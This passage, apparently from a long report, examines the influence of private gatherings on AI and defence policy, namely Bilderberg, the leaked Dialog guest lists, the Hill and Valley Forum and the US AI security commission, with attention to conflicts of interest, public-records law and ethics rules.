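An official who accepts hospitality from a supplier while overseeing purchases from it may have a conflict of interest, depending on the value of the hospitality and the official's role. Bilderberg could make this easier to judge by publishing each meeting's donors alongside the guest list.

### The criticism and the candour defence

Charlie Skelton, who has reported on Bilderberg for the Guardian for many years, focuses on the business ties between guests. His 2025 report from Stockholm is full of jokes, but readers can check its main claims. Saab, whose chair Marcus Wallenberg hosted the meeting, had invested in Helsing. So had Daniel Ek of Spotify, another guest. Helsing was working with Mistral, in which Schmidt had invested, and Thiel was a major funder of Anduril. Kratsios and Kevin Harrington, the two senior White House officials present, had both worked for Thiel's investment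 firm.

The guest lists show Harrington as a managing director of Thiel Capital in 2024, a senior director on the National Security Council in 2025 and a former holder of that post in 2026. This is a clear case of the revolving door. It is a conflict of interest only if Harrington still had a stake in Thiel's companies, or expected to return to them, while working on decisions that affected them. The investments among the other guests give them a shared interest in European and American governments buying more drones, and they would have that interest even if they had not met in Stockholm.

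The organisers make the usual argument for the Chatham House Rule, that people speak more freely when nobody will quote them. A minister who doubts that export controls on AI chips are working can hear from an AI executive, a general and a foreign counterpart in one afternoon, and can change position without the press reporting a U-turn the next day. Since Bilderberg takes no votes, guests have no joint text to negotiate, and a company that wants a particular clause in a law must still lobby for it elsewhere.

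In *The Bilderberg Meetings*, an interview in the Georgetown Journal of International Affairs, Kantor accepts this argument "to some extent" because everyone sometimes wants to talk in private. But he also thinks secrecy leaves room for lobbying, cronyism and even corruption. His example is Bilderberg's first chair, Prince Bernhard of the Netherlands, who was implicated in the aircraft maker Lockheed's bribery scandal in the 1970s. Kantor does not connect the bribes to anything that happened at a meeting.

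Candour is a good reason to conceal who said what, but a weaker reason to publish nothing about the discussions. A short summary without names would tell outsiders which ideas about AI or procurement came up while exposing nobody. Bilderberg used to be more open. It held a press conference before each meeting for several decades, until the 1990s, and says it stopped for lack of interest. It also produced internal reports of its discussions, and some of these, mostly from the Cold War, are now online. Candour also doesn't explain the choice of guests, since a union president can keep a confidence as well as a chief executive can.

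Some guests may also be less candid than the defence assumes. Andrew Kakabadse, who co-wrote a book based on interviews with past attendees, reports that guests worry afterwards about whether they will be invited again, and he believes the wish to return shapes what they think. If so, a guest may speak freely about a government's mistakes but more carefully about the interests of the committee members who decide next year's invitations.

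The European Commission has offered a different defence, that enough information is already public. In May 2023 a member of the European Parliament asked why three commissioners had gone to Lisbon and how the discussions would influence EU policy (European Parliament, *Is the participation of three commissioners in the 2023 Bilderberg Meeting compatible with democracy?*, 2023). Vice-President Jourová replied that commissioners attend such meetings to hear different perspectives, that Bilderberg publishes its participants and themes, and that commissioners have disclosed their policy meetings with outside organisations since 2014 (Jourová, *Answer given by Vice-President Jourová on behalf of the European Commission*, 2023).

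The EU was still negotiating its AI Act at the time, and Altman and Hassabis were both on the guest list. No one can tell from a published topic of "AI" whether a commissioner heard arguments about the Act, or who made them. Disclosure rules designed for meetings with a single company or lobby group are also poorly suited to three days of informal conversation among more than a hundred people.

### What past meetings did

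The best evidence about Bilderberg's influence comes from its early years, because historians can now read its archive. *Informal Alliance* (Gijswijt, 2018) covers 1952 to 1968 and treats the meetings as informal diplomacy, private contact that helped Americans and Europeans understand each other during the Cold War. Gijswijt takes that role seriously but rejects claims that the CIA created Bilderberg or that it acted as a secret world government.

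For the following decades, researchers have had to rely mainly on guest lists and interviews. *The dynamics of third dimensional power in determining a pre-orientation to policymaking* (Richardson, 2009) analyses interviews with sixteen people who attended between 1991 and 2008, including former ministers, bankers, newspaper editors and five past or present steering committee members. Richardson examined how guests come to agree, drawing on the political theorist Steven Lukes's argument that power can work by shaping what people want, so that nobody has to overrule them.

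Richardson found that guests often help make certain ideas respectable without realising it, through socialising and trying to fit in. Kwak found something similar among financial regulators. But the guests also argued, and Richardson describes any consensus as "far from absolute and highly idiosyncratic". Richardson later turned the research into a book with Andrew and Nada Kakabadse. *Bilderberg People* argues that elite networks matter largely because they give ideas legitimacy.

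The sample is limited. All sixteen interviewees were men, and the thirteen whom Richardson interviewed himself came from Europe and Turkey. Unsolicited letters and emails had gone unanswered, so he reached them through eight intermediaries, who may have steered him towards people who were comfortable talking. Kantor, who otherwise admires the research, points out that the interviews contain few surprises, either because nothing surprising happened or because the guests held something back. The interviews also predate the arrival of today's AI companies.

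Kantor concludes that Bilderberg has real influence, but less than it used to. He considers its contribution to the euro its greatest achievement. Étienne Davignon, a former chair, hinted that the meetings had helped create the currency, and every president of the European Central Bank had attended at least once before taking office. Bilderberg also cares about European unity and transatlantic trade, yet Britain voted to leave the EU in 2016 and talks on an EU-US trade agreement collapsed. If Bilderberg could direct events, it would presumably have prevented at least one of these outcomes.

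The one fairly specific account of lobbying at a meeting comes from Kantor, who reports that José Manuel Barroso, a former president of the European Commission and a member of the steering committee, used the 2016 meeting to promote Kristalina Georgieva, a fellow guest, as the next UN secretary general. The job went to António Guterres, who had also attended Bilderberg. Someone with only the guest lists would count his appointment as a success for the network, although the only known lobbying effort was for Georgieva.

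### Why "discussed, then happened" is weak evidence

Many claims about Bilderberg follow the same pattern: a topic is on the programme or a politician is on the guest list, something related happens later, and a writer concludes that the meeting helped to cause it. One difficulty is that topics such as "Europe", "China", "Russia" and "AI" are so broad that almost any major event of the following year will match. The committee also picks subjects that are already in the news. In June 2025 the topics included the Middle East and nuclear proliferation, and Israel began bombing Iran during the first evening's dinner. If the attack had come a month later, it would have looked like strong evidence that the meeting had influenced events.

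The guests create a similar problem, since the committee looks for people who are on their way up. The 2024 list included Mark Carney, Friedrich Merz, Kaja Kallas and Rutte. Within a year, Carney was prime minister of Canada, Merz was chancellor of Germany, Kallas was the EU's foreign policy chief and Rutte was secretary general of NATO. But Merz already led Germany's largest opposition party, and Rutte was the favourite for the NATO job before the Madrid meeting. Kantor found dozens of politicians who rose to high office after attending, but describes the evidence that Bilderberg helps careers as mixed.

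The partnerships between AI developers and defence firms offer a small test of whether shared attendance at Bilderberg matters. Anthropic and Palantir announced their partnership five months after Amodei and Karp both attended the 2024 meeting in Madrid. OpenAI and Anduril announced theirs a month later, although OpenAI had nobody at that meeting. Mistral and Helsing became partners in February 2025, four months before their leaders first appeared on the same Bilderberg list. These companies had obvious commercial reasons to work together, and did so with or without Bilderberg.

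Clark and Kratsios both attended the Washington meeting in April 2026. That month, Amodei also had what Anthropic called productive talks at the White House. In June, the administration barred foreigners from using Anthropic's most advanced models. Depending on which of these events an account includes, Bilderberg could appear to have helped Anthropic or hurt it. Choosing between these accounts would require evidence of what Clark and Kratsios discussed, if they spoke at all, and of what the White House was planning before the meeting.

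## The Dialog retreats and the leak of June 2026

Dialog is an invitation-only network that Peter Thiel and the technology investor Auren Hoffman founded in 2006. It brings politicians, executives, investors and writers together for off-the-record retreats, and journalists often compare it to Bilderberg. Unlike Bilderberg, it has never published a guest list. In June 2026, two lists of names from its records became public. They link people from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Palantir to the same network as the US Army secretary and NATO's top commander in Europe. Being listed does not always mean that a person attended.

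### How Dialog works

A Dialog retreat consists mostly of small, moderated conversations with assigned seats. Axios' *Scoop* (2025) lists AI's energy demands, political realignments and the care of ageing parents as typical subjects. The network has grown well beyond one annual gathering, with more than 1,000 paying members, three large retreats and over 150 dinners a year, according to Byline Times' *Peter Thiel’s Least Secret Network Is Just One Small Part*. In August 2025 its leaders were looking for a site in Virginia, within commuting distance of Washington, for a permanent campus.

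WIRED's *How the Peter Thiel-Linked Dialog Club Secretly Ranks Its Members* (2026) reports that Dialog grades its guests by wealth and fame, tracks their relationships and uses algorithms to help decide whom they should meet and sit beside. The seating plans would therefore show which guests had a real chance to talk.

News reports tend to exaggerate Thiel's role. IrishCentral's *Billionaire Peter Thiel's group takes legal action over axed Powerscourt conference* (2026) describes him as the host of the retreat planned for August 2026, but Dialog has told an Irish court that he had no part in organising it. Hoffman owns Stonebrick LLC, the company that runs Dialog, and none of the former participants who spoke to Byline Times had met Thiel at an event. Thiel's name appeared with Hoffman's on a 2014 invitation and may have helped to attract guests, but Palantir's link to Dialog through him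 is looser than its link to Bilderberg.

### Two lists

In mid-June 2026 an anonymous tip led the Swiss activist hacker maia arson crimew to a directory of 113 names in the code of Dialog's website. In *Leak Exposes Members of Peter Thiel’s Secretive ‘Dialog’ Society*, a WIRED investigation, Cameron and Almazova confirmed that the directory was genuine. A different source gave them the 222-name registration list for the August retreat near Dublin.

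Dialog told the people affected that "a well-known criminal" had hacked it. US prosecutors indicted crimew on hacking-related charges in 2021, but no court has convicted her. Straight Arrow's *Where Peter Thiel’s secret network is placing blame for data leak* reports that neither its own findings nor an analysis by WIRED and several security experts pointed to a break-in. Anyone could read the directory in the source code of Dialog's home page.

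| | Website directory | Registration list |
|---|---|---|
| Names | 113 | 222 |
| Status of each person | Not given; could be a member, a past guest or someone Dialog only invited | Marked as, for example, "active member" or "guest" |
| Dates | None | The August 2026 retreat, plus earlier retreats each person attended |
| Frontier developers | Greg Brockman and Jason Kwon of OpenAI | Tom Lue of Google DeepMind |
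| Officials include | Treasury secretary Scott Bessent, Senator Ted Cruz | General Alexus Grynkewich of NATO |

The directory is weak evidence about any one person. It lists the actor Josh Brolin, who was nominated by a former head of Uber but says he has never attended. Kaja Kallas, the EU's foreign policy chief, also denies attending, although she appears in the leaked data and Axios named her as a past participant in 2025. Axios also named Colorado's governor, Jared Polis, as a guest, and later added a statement from his office that he was not a member and did not recall attending.

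The registration list is better evidence, but it shows only who planned to attend, and 33 people had pulled out by late July. Readers can also confuse people who share a name. A list of past participants attached to a 2014 invitation includes a "Jeff Epstein", but Cameron and Almazova established that this was a former finance chief of the software company Oracle, not the sex offender.

### The overlap between AI, defence and government

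Gazetteer SF's *Peter’s Friends* found Brockman, OpenAI's president, and Kwon, its chief strategy officer, in the website directory. Gazetteer SF did not have the registration list, so its article cannot show whether either man planned to go to Ireland. The evidence is stronger for Google DeepMind, because Lue, who leads its global affairs work, was on the registration list with several other Google and DeepMind executives.

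On the defence side, Cameron and Almazova highlight Palantir co-founder Joe Lonsdale. They place him in the same society as Army secretary Daniel Driscoll, whose department buys Palantir's software, and Jim Himes, the senior Democrat on the House Intelligence Committee, which oversees other Palantir customers. They appear to be describing the website directory, which does not show that the three ever attended the same retreat. Lonsdale left Palantir's management years ago, so whether he gains from its contracts depends on what shares he still owns.

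The registration list includes Grynkewich and records him as attending since 2021, four years before he took the NATO post. It also includes Randy Kroszner, a former US Federal Reserve governor who now sits on the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee. Kroszner's experience is in overseeing banks, so he is less relevant to AI than Margrethe Vestager, the former EU competition commissioner who went to Bilderberg in April.

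Hoffman's own business interests overlap with some officials' work. He founded SafeGraph and LiveRamp, two important consumer data companies. Bessent's department writes rules on financial data, and Cruz chairs the Senate committee that oversees the Federal Trade Commission, which enforces data privacy. An official who accepts a favour from Dialog may therefore be taking it from someone whose businesses the official helps to regulate.

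The August programme included sessions called "Battlefield Technologies", "Navigating WWIII", "Democracy Under Surveillance" and "How's Your Sex Life?". The titles do not show whether Lue or Grynkewich would have attended any of these sessions.

Dialog's sign-up form asked registrants to predict the future. Many wrote about AI, and several expected mass job losses followed by a revival of trade unions. Cameron and Almazova name no union officials among the registrants, but they name too small a part of the list to show whether Dialog left out labour or independent safety voices.

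### Private email and public-records law

None of the 222 registrants used a government email address. Cameron and Almazova write that this kept the registrants' attendance out of the email systems subject to public-records laws. Those laws may still apply to their attendance.

The US Freedom of Information Act (FOIA) lets anyone request records from federal executive agencies. In general, a document is an agency record if the agency created or obtained it and controls it. Whether an email is on an official or private account does not by itself decide whether it is an agency record. John Holdren, a White House science adviser, had an email account at a private research centre. In 2016, a federal appeals court in Washington held in *Competitive Enterprise Institute v. Office of Science and Technology Policy* that his agency could not refuse to search for work emails just because they were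 on that account. Since 2014, a separate federal records law has required officials who use a private account for government business to copy the message to an official account or forward it there within 20 days.

These laws still leave large gaps:

- FOIA does not cover Congress, so nobody can use it to obtain messages from Himes or Cruz.
- It does not cover officials' private affairs. If an official goes to a retreat on leave and pays for it personally, the registration form may not be an agency record.
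- Agencies usually rely on officials to search their own private accounts, and outsiders have little chance of noticing a missing message.
- It does not cover private companies such as Stonebrick.

FOIA does not cover NATO, but it does cover US European Command, which Grynkewich also heads. If he had planned to attend in an official role, his travel orders, work calendar and any ethics advice would be agency records, even if he had registered with a personal account. A journalist would probably learn more by requesting those records than by requesting his emails with Dialog, though the command could withhold parts on security grounds.

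People normally use a private email address for private events, so using one is not suspicious in itself. But it means a search of government mailboxes may find nothing, and without the leak few outsiders would have known to ask.

### Gift and travel rules

A Dialog retreat can cost more than $16,000, but the organisers offer large discounts to guests they want who cannot afford the full price. Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament and a critic of the technology industry, went to the 2019 retreat in Venice. She told Byline Times that she did not recall paying a fee and that Dialog had probably covered her flight and hotel.

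Such an offer could count as a gift to a serving US official. The executive branch's Standards of Ethical Conduct generally prohibit gifts from people who do business with an official's agency or are regulated by it, and gifts offered because of the official's position. There is an exception for gifts worth up to $20 at a time and $50 a year from one source. The table applies these rules to a $16,000 place, assuming that Dialog invited the official because of their position.

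| Arrangement | Value of the gift | What the official needs |
|---|---|---|
| The official pays the full price | None | No gift approval |
| Dialog charges $6,000 | $10,000 | Written approval, unless the discount is open to the public or to all government employees |
| Dialog waives the fee | $16,000 | Written approval |
| Dialog also pays for the flight and hotel | $16,000 plus the travel | Written approval for the fee, and separate authority for the travel |

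The approval would usually come under an exception for "widely attended gatherings". An agency ethics official must find that many people with a range of views will attend, and that the agency's interest in having the invited official there outweighs concern that the gift could appear to influence decisions. A retreat for 222 people from politics, business and the arts could well qualify.

The exception covers the fee, meals and materials, but not flights or hotel rooms. If the $16,000 included a room at a five-star hotel, the ethics official would have to consider the room separately. For official trips, the agency itself can accept travel payments from a private host. It must report payments above $250 to the Office of Government Ethics, which makes the reports public.

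This makes it difficult for an official to accept a free place and also treat the retreat as purely private. The exception requires the agency to have an interest in the official's attendance, and the written approval is an agency record that the public can request.

Congressional rules allow members to accept free attendance at some large events connected with their work. If a private host pays for a trip, members need advance approval from an ethics committee and must disclose the trip afterwards. If Dialog paid for a legislator's travel to Ireland, the trip should therefore appear in public filings.

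An official named on either list may have paid in full, so the listing alone does not show that they received a gift. Dialog expected to owe about €1.9 million in refunds after the August retreat fell through, or roughly €8,600 per registrant. That is well below the full price, which suggests that many guests paid less, although some may not have paid yet.

### The cancelled retreat in Ireland

The August retreat was planned for the Powerscourt Hotel in County Wicklow. Opposition politicians called for it to be cancelled, and pro-Palestinian groups organised protests over Palantir's work with the Israeli military. The hotel cancelled the event on 3 July, according to The Irish Times' *Wicklow hotel cancels ‘secretive’ Peter Thiel group conference* (2026).

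Stonebrick is suing the hotel and the estate that owns the land for breach of contract. The hotel says that protests, threats and security concerns entitled it to cancel. The two sides disagree about how serious the danger was. Stonebrick says a local police inspector advised that the event could go ahead safely with a substantial policing operation, according to Echo Live's *Powerscourt conference cancelled after threats of protests and blockades, court hears*. But according to court filings reported by The Currency, police warned of the "highest level of security risk".

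Dialog had found another venue by late July. The Currency reports that the judge, Eileen Roberts, said she could not tell how much money was at stake, given that the event was booked elsewhere. The booking does not prove that the retreat went ahead.

Several European politicians and officials had to explain their links to Dialog. *Government asked to clarify if ministers invited to Peter Thiel-linked conference* (Walsh, 2026) reports that an opposition member of the Irish parliament asked whether any ministers were on the guest list. Senator Lynn Ruane, who had agreed to attend, said she had not done her usual checks and called it an "error of judgement", according to Echo Live's *Controversy over planned Peter Thiel conference at Powerscourt Estate*. Tanya Harrington, a commissioner at Ireland's energy regulator, said she had never been to a Dialog event and would not go to this one. The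 Ditch's *Irish energy regulator was going to attend Thiel event in Powerscourt Hotel* reports that another member had nominated her.

The European Commission denied that Kallas would attend. Jens Spahn, who leads the German conservatives in parliament and had been to five retreats since 2018, apparently withdrew before the hotel cancelled. In the United States, none of the people whom Cameron and Almazova named replied to their questions, and there is no known ethics complaint against any American official on the lists.

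### The arguments about Dialog

Dialog's defenders say it gets people with opposing politics to talk honestly. A source told Axios that secrecy lets guests share "controversial and concerning ideas" they would not be comfortable raising elsewhere. Spahn said he valued exchanging ideas with people who disagreed with him. Kim Scott, a business author who has been to several Dialog dinners and worries about the power of Silicon Valley billionaires, asked why Thiel was the only person bringing conservatives and liberals together.

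Some evidence supports this defence. Dialog invited Schaake, who campaigns for tighter limits on American technology companies, and the actress Sophia Bush, who came to discuss a documentary about deepfake pornography. The New York Times columnist Ezra Klein, who attended in 2018 and 2022, said nobody had asked him to keep his presence secret.

Klein's account makes Dialog look less like a secret society, but it also weakens the case for hiding the guest list. If guests can say they attended without harming candour, the organisers could publish the names, as Bilderberg does. The organisers could respond that publicity would keep people away, and the withdrawals in Ireland are some evidence for that. But those guests were reacting to a leak and a protest campaign, and a routine announcement might cause less alarm.

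Shekhovtsov (2026), in *The Dialog Files*, makes the most serious accusation, that Dialog is moving towards "techno-oligarchic state capture". He compares names from 2013, 2022 and 2026, and sees idealists who wanted to use technology for civic purposes giving way to people in power. His evidence has several problems:

- The 2013 and 2022 lists appear to show whom Dialog invited, not who came.
- He counts Bessent among the names for 2026, but Cameron and Almazova place Bessent in the undated website directory.
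- He sees no sign of sitting US state power at the 2022 retreat, yet Grynkewich, a serving general, had reportedly been attending since 2021.
- He thinks Dialog chose Ireland because most American technology companies have their EU base there. But the same hotel had hosted a Dialog event in August 2018, according to The Ditch's *Powerscourt Hotel first hosted Peter Thiel event in 2018*, so the organisers may simply have gone back to a place they knew.

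Even a perfect list would not meet Carpenter and Moss's test for capture.

Byline Times more cautiously says that Dialog's methods fit those of an "influence machine", though it rejects the idea that Thiel directs a secret society: Dialog recruits powerful people, encourages them to confide in one another and keeps track of who gets on with whom. These methods could build the personal ties that Kwak describes in his account of cultural capture. Dialog's files record which retreats each person attended, which could help researchers test whether those ties change officials' decisions.

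## The Hill and Valley Forum in Washington

The Hill and Valley Forum, named after Capitol Hill and Silicon Valley, is an annual conference where technology investors and executives meet members of Congress and administration officials. Unlike Dialog, it livestreams its daytime sessions, though its dinner is private. Journalists have credited its organisers with helping to pass the 2024 law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or face a US ban. That reported role in a specific law is better evidence of influence than a guest list alone.

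### From private dinner to public conference

Jacob Helberg, Christian Garrett and Delian Asparouhov founded the forum. Helberg was an adviser to Palantir's chief executive and is now a senior State Department official. Garrett is a partner at the investment firm 137 Ventures, and Asparouhov is a partner at Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's investment firm. They first imagined four tables of ten people, according to Axios' *Why Hill and Valley is defense tech's "Rosetta Stone"* (2025). In 2022 Helberg brought about 100 investors and lawmakers to a dinner on Washington's Embassy Row, according to the Daily Herald's *The tech billionaires who helped ban TikTok want to write AI rules*, a reprint of a May 2024 Washington Post report. More dinners followed, and Wikipedia's *Hill and Valley Forum* dates the forum itself to one in March 2023, held before TikTok's chief executive testified to Congress.

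The Hill and Valley Forum held its first public conference on 1 May 2024. The 2025 forum met at the Capitol, and that July the group co-hosted an AI summit headlined by President Trump. The 2026 forum was held on 24 March in the Andrew W. Mellon Auditorium. *Welcome to the war party* (Dwoskin, 2026) reports that about 1,500 people milled around the lobby and hundreds more queued outside. The organisers say the forum attracts more sitting members of Congress than any other private gathering, including the World Economic Forum and the Munich Security Conference (Hill & Valley Forum, 2026).

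The public can watch the panels but not the dinner. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick spoke at the 2025 dinner, held at Union Station. TBPN Digest (2025), which summarises a technology talk show, describes that dinner as strictly off the record, with 17 Republicans and 17 Democrats. The organisers also run "Leadership Dialogues", where small groups of policymakers, founders and investors can talk candidly, according to Hill & Valley Forum's *Bridging Washington and Silicon Valley*.

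Founders Fund sponsored the 2024 dinner. *AI Villains and the Trump Administration* (2026), a profile of Helberg by the Revolving Door Project, which monitors corporate influence on government, reports that Palantir has sponsored the annual event. Neither source gives an amount. Garrett's firm has invested in Anduril, SpaceX and the manufacturer Hadrian, to which the US Navy committed $900 million in early 2026 for a submarine parts factory. Two of the three founders therefore work for investors that gain when the government buys more from young defence companies.

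### Speakers and guests

The table lists people who attended each forum, according to news reports or the organisers' announcements. It is incomplete, so a longer list in one year does not mean that more people came.

| Year | Frontier developers | Defence AI firms | Congress | Administration |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | Jack Clark (Anthropic) | Alex Karp (Palantir), Matt Steckman (Anduril) | Mike Johnson, Chuck Schumer, Cory Booker, John Thune, Todd Young, Jay Obernolte and others | Officials from the CIA and Department of Homeland Security were due to attend |
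| 2025 | Kevin Weil (OpenAI), Ruth Porat (Google), leaders from Anthropic | Karp | Johnson, Jack Reed | Emil Michael (Pentagon), Lutnick |
| 2026 | Brad Lightcap (OpenAI) | Shyam Sankar (Palantir), Trae Stephens (Anduril) | Johnson, Rick Scott, Jim Banks, Maria Cantwell, Josh Gottheimer | Michael Duffey (Pentagon), Jared Isaacman (NASA), Helberg |

The entries for Clark and Steckman are based on a Chinese-language report by Wenxuecity (2024). Lightcap's entry is based on advance announcements, including Axios' *OpenAI and Palantir execs to headline Hill & Valley Forum* (2026).

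In 2025 the Pentagon's Michael shared a panel with OpenAI's Weil and Google's Porat, according to Newcomer's *In Washington, Silicon Valley’s Iconoclasts Cheer an America-First Consensus*. Both companies won their large Pentagon contracts within about three months of the panel. The event gave the buyer and two sellers a chance to talk, but they spoke in front of an audience, and contracts of that size often take longer than three months to arrange.

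No union leader or independent safety researcher appears in the table or among the 24 past speakers and attendees shown in Hill & Valley Forum's *Hill and Valley Forum 2025*. Twelve of those 24 are politicians or officials, and the other twelve are executives or investors. A union leader or safety researcher could still have been in the audience. The closest to a dissenter in Dwoskin's account is Bryan Johnson, a longevity entrepreneur who came to remind people that war is bad for their health.

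Safety and jobs come up at the forum mainly through company executives. Newcomer found that in 2025 leaders from OpenAI and Anthropic supported much of the forum's America-first programme and no longer made even token references to safety. *Washington and Silicon Valley have found their common enemy* (Munis, 2026) reports that in 2026 Sankar told the audience that AI labs' pursuit of human-level AI can become "a pathology", and gave warnings about mass job losses as an example, which a union economist might have disputed.

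### Helberg's route from Palantir to the State Department

Helberg worked on policy at Google from 2016 to 2020 and then wrote *The Wires of War*, a book about technological conflict between democracies and authoritarian states. Kevin McCarthy, a Republican who later became House Speaker, admired it and appointed him to the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on the security risks of trade with China. Helberg served on the commission in 2023 and 2024 while advising Karp at Palantir.

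Experts told The Intercept for *Tech Official Pushing TikTok Ban Could Reap Windfall From U.S.–China Cold War* (2024) that nothing in the law appeared to bar Helberg from holding both positions. It was still a conflict of interest in the ordinary sense, because he was advising Congress on China while working for a company that could profit from greater hostility towards it. He did not disclose his Palantir job consistently. His commission biography opened with it, and a public letter to senators that he wrote with the investor Vinod Khosla in April 2024 named both roles. But no one mentioned Palantir at a commission hearing that February, where he attacked TikTok.

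In 2024 he gave $1 million to a group supporting Trump's campaign, and Trump later nominated him as under secretary of state for economic growth, energy and the environment. His ethics agreement, signed in May 2025, required him to sell Palantir shares worth between $100,001 and $250,000 within 90 days of his confirmation. Those shares were at most about 0.2% of his reported assets, which the Revolving Door Project puts at between $112 million and more than $426 million. He retained interests in Founders Fund and in Khosla Ventures, where his husband, Keith Rabois, is a managing director. He planned to keep stakes in companies including OpenAI, Anduril and SpaceX, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Ex-Palantir Adviser to Keep SpaceX, OpenAI Stakes in Trump Role* (2025).

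Sludge (2025) reports that Helberg acknowledged these investments created a heightened risk of conflicts, but senators barely discussed them at his confirmation hearing. The Senate confirmed him on 7 October 2025. In the U.S. Office of Government Ethics' *Ethics Agreement Compliance Certification*, he stated that he had completed the promised resignations before taking office.

The law that bars officials from matters affecting their own finances also covers their spouses' finances. This is awkward for Helberg, whose job is to attract investment into AI supply chains. At the 2026 forum, he announced an investment consortium that includes the Japanese company SoftBank, a major investor in OpenAI. Dwoskin writes that Helberg is now in some ways "both the salesman making a pitch and the buyer who receives it". Helberg responded that he had not helped to organise the conference. His response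 addresses a complaint about the invitations, but a list of the decisions from which he has recused himself would be more informative about his investments.

### Did the forum help pass the TikTok law?

The strongest claim comes from the Washington Post report in the Daily Herald, which credits the group with "helping draft and promote" the law. The evidence for the promotion is good. Helberg said he had spoken to more than 100 members of Congress about TikTok. He flew to Washington three times a week, accepted every television invitation and hosted lawmakers at his home in Miami. The dinners also gave the group a private channel to Mike Gallagher, the Republican who co-sponsored the bill and left Congress in April 2024 to join Palantir. The Post does not identify any wording the group contributed to the law.

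President Biden signed the law on 24 April 2024, a week before the first public conference, so the conference cannot have helped it pass. Forbes calls the conference "something of a victory lap" for Helberg. Any influence must have come through the earlier dinners and his own lobbying.

US officials were concerned about TikTok before the dinners began. In August 2020 Trump issued one order prohibiting dealings with its owner, ByteDance, and another telling ByteDance to sell its US business. Courts blocked the first order, and ByteDance then negotiated unsuccessfully with the government in 2021 and 2022, according to the U.S. Supreme Court's *TikTok Inc. et al. v. Garland* (2025). The House Energy and Commerce Committee's report on the bill, *Protecting Americans from Foreign Adversary Controlled Applications Act* (2024), cites public warnings from the heads of the FBI and CIA in late 2022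 and several classified briefings in 2023.

The drafting began in March 2023, when Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, met the chair of the Energy and Commerce Committee, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *‘Thunder run’* (2024), a reprint of a New York Times report. By November the group working on the bill still had fewer than 20 key people. They brought in the Justice Department, whose officials explained how to word it so that it would survive a challenge on free speech grounds. The bill then moved very quickly:

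| Date in 2024 | Step |
|---|---|
| 5 March | Gallagher and the Democrat Raja Krishnamoorthi introduce the bill |
| 7 March | The Energy and Commerce Committee approves it by 50 votes to 0 |
| 13 March | The House passes it by 352 to 65 |
| 23 April | The Senate passes a revised version, as part of a foreign aid package, by 79 to 18 |
| 24 April | Biden signs it |

The Dispatch's *How a Bipartisan Group Overcame the Odds* reconstructs the same events from interviews with lawmakers and aides. It does not mention Helberg or the forum, and it gives several other explanations for the vote. After the Hamas attack of October 2023, some members thought TikTok was promoting anti-Israel content. Krishnamoorthi said classified intelligence had strengthened his view. TikTok also hurt its own case by directing users to call Congress, and some of the callers were young children. House leaders then attached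 the bill to aid for Ukraine, Israel and Taiwan, which made it much harder for the Senate to delay.

The RESTRICT Act, the main attempt to deal with TikTok in 2023, had 26 Senate co-sponsors but failed, even though Helberg was already campaigning and the dinners had begun. The group's lobbying was evidently not enough on its own. It may have kept attention on the issue until the other conditions were right, and introducing sceptical senators to investors could have won some votes. But it is unlikely to have been decisive in the House, where the later bill passed by a margin of 287.

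Proving that the group changed the text would require dated drafts or emails between Helberg and Gallagher's staff, which FOIA does not cover. Showing capture would also require showing that the law harmed the public. The Supreme Court unanimously upheld the law in January 2025 and found that Congress would have passed it over data collection alone. The Court ruled only on whether the law was constitutional, and it gave substantial weight to the government's view of the threat. Still, anyone who calls the law a case of capture has to explain why those security reasons were inadequate.

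Helberg then turned to AI policy. By May 2024, he and his associates were preparing an executive order to undo Biden's AI rules if Trump became president again. Trump revoked those rules on returning to office, and the Revolving Door Project says Helberg "got exactly what he wanted". But Trump had promised in December 2023 to cancel Biden's order, so comparing Helberg's draft with what Trump signed would be a better test of Helberg's influence than the revocation alone.

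### Who defines the threat

The organisers argue that Washington and Silicon Valley used to misunderstand each other, to China's advantage. Helberg told Axios that China had "civil-military fusion" while America had "civil-military confusion", and he called the forum a Rosetta Stone that could translate between the two sides. Legislators who vote on chip exports or drone budgets do need to know what the technology can do, and few of them have built any. The forum's spokesperson points out that Democrats speak there and says it will continue under any administration.

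Critics object that the people warning about the threat from China also sell the products meant to counter it. William Hartung, an arms industry researcher at the Quincy Institute, a think tank that favours military restraint, told The Intercept that China hawks in the technology industry present subsidies for their own sector as the only way to win. Anduril has marketed its weapons as a means of stopping an invasion of Taiwan. Helberg answers that companies also profited from making weapons in the Second World War, and that the whole country benefited.

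Companies can be right about a threat even when they have something to sell, and the FBI and CIA directors, who were not selling weapons, were also worried about TikTok. The companies' commercial interest is a stronger objection when the discussion turns to solutions. A legislator who hears about Taiwan from Anduril will learn a lot about autonomous weapons and probably less about diplomacy or cheaper, older equipment that might do the job. Richard Painter, chief White House ethics lawyer under George W. Bush, compared the forum unfavourably with the Aspen Security Forum, where academics at least provide some "window dressing" between officials and contractors.

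In 2026 the guests' main dispute was over Nvidia, which had recently received permission to sell advanced AI chips to China. Johnson, the House Speaker, asked the executives to accept "some minor constraints" and keep American technology out of rivals' hands. Banks had sponsored a bill that would make chip companies offer their products to American customers first. Both men accepted the industry's warnings about China and used them to argue for limits on what some of its companies could sell.

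## The US National Security Commission on AI and the law on open meetings

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence in August 2018 to advise Congress and the president on AI and defence. Although the commission was part of the government, it met in private from March 2019 until the summer of 2020, when a privacy group won a court order under the Federal Advisory Committee Act (FACA). The lawsuit produced thousands of pages of internal records, so outsiders know more about this commission than about any of the private forums.

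### The commission and its members

Congress told the commission to consider how to "advance the development" of AI to meet US security and defence needs. Its mandate also covered the ethics of military AI and the risks under international humanitarian law. Party leaders on six congressional committees appointed 12 of the 15 members, the defence secretary appointed two and the commerce secretary one, according to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia's *Electronic Privacy Information Center v. National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The commission's initial budget of $10 million came from Pentagon funds.

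Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief and Bilderberg donor, chaired the commission. He was still a technical adviser to Google's parent company when the government announced the members. The vice chair was Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary who had launched Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage. Four other members worked for large cloud computing companies, all of which had sold to the Pentagon or tried to.

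| Commissioner | Employer | The employer's defence business at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Andy Jassy | Amazon Web Services | Ran a cloud service for US intelligence agencies; bid for JEDI, a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion, and sued after losing |
| Eric Horvitz | Microsoft | Won JEDI in October 2019 |
| Safra Catz | Oracle | Bid for JEDI and challenged the bidding rules in court |
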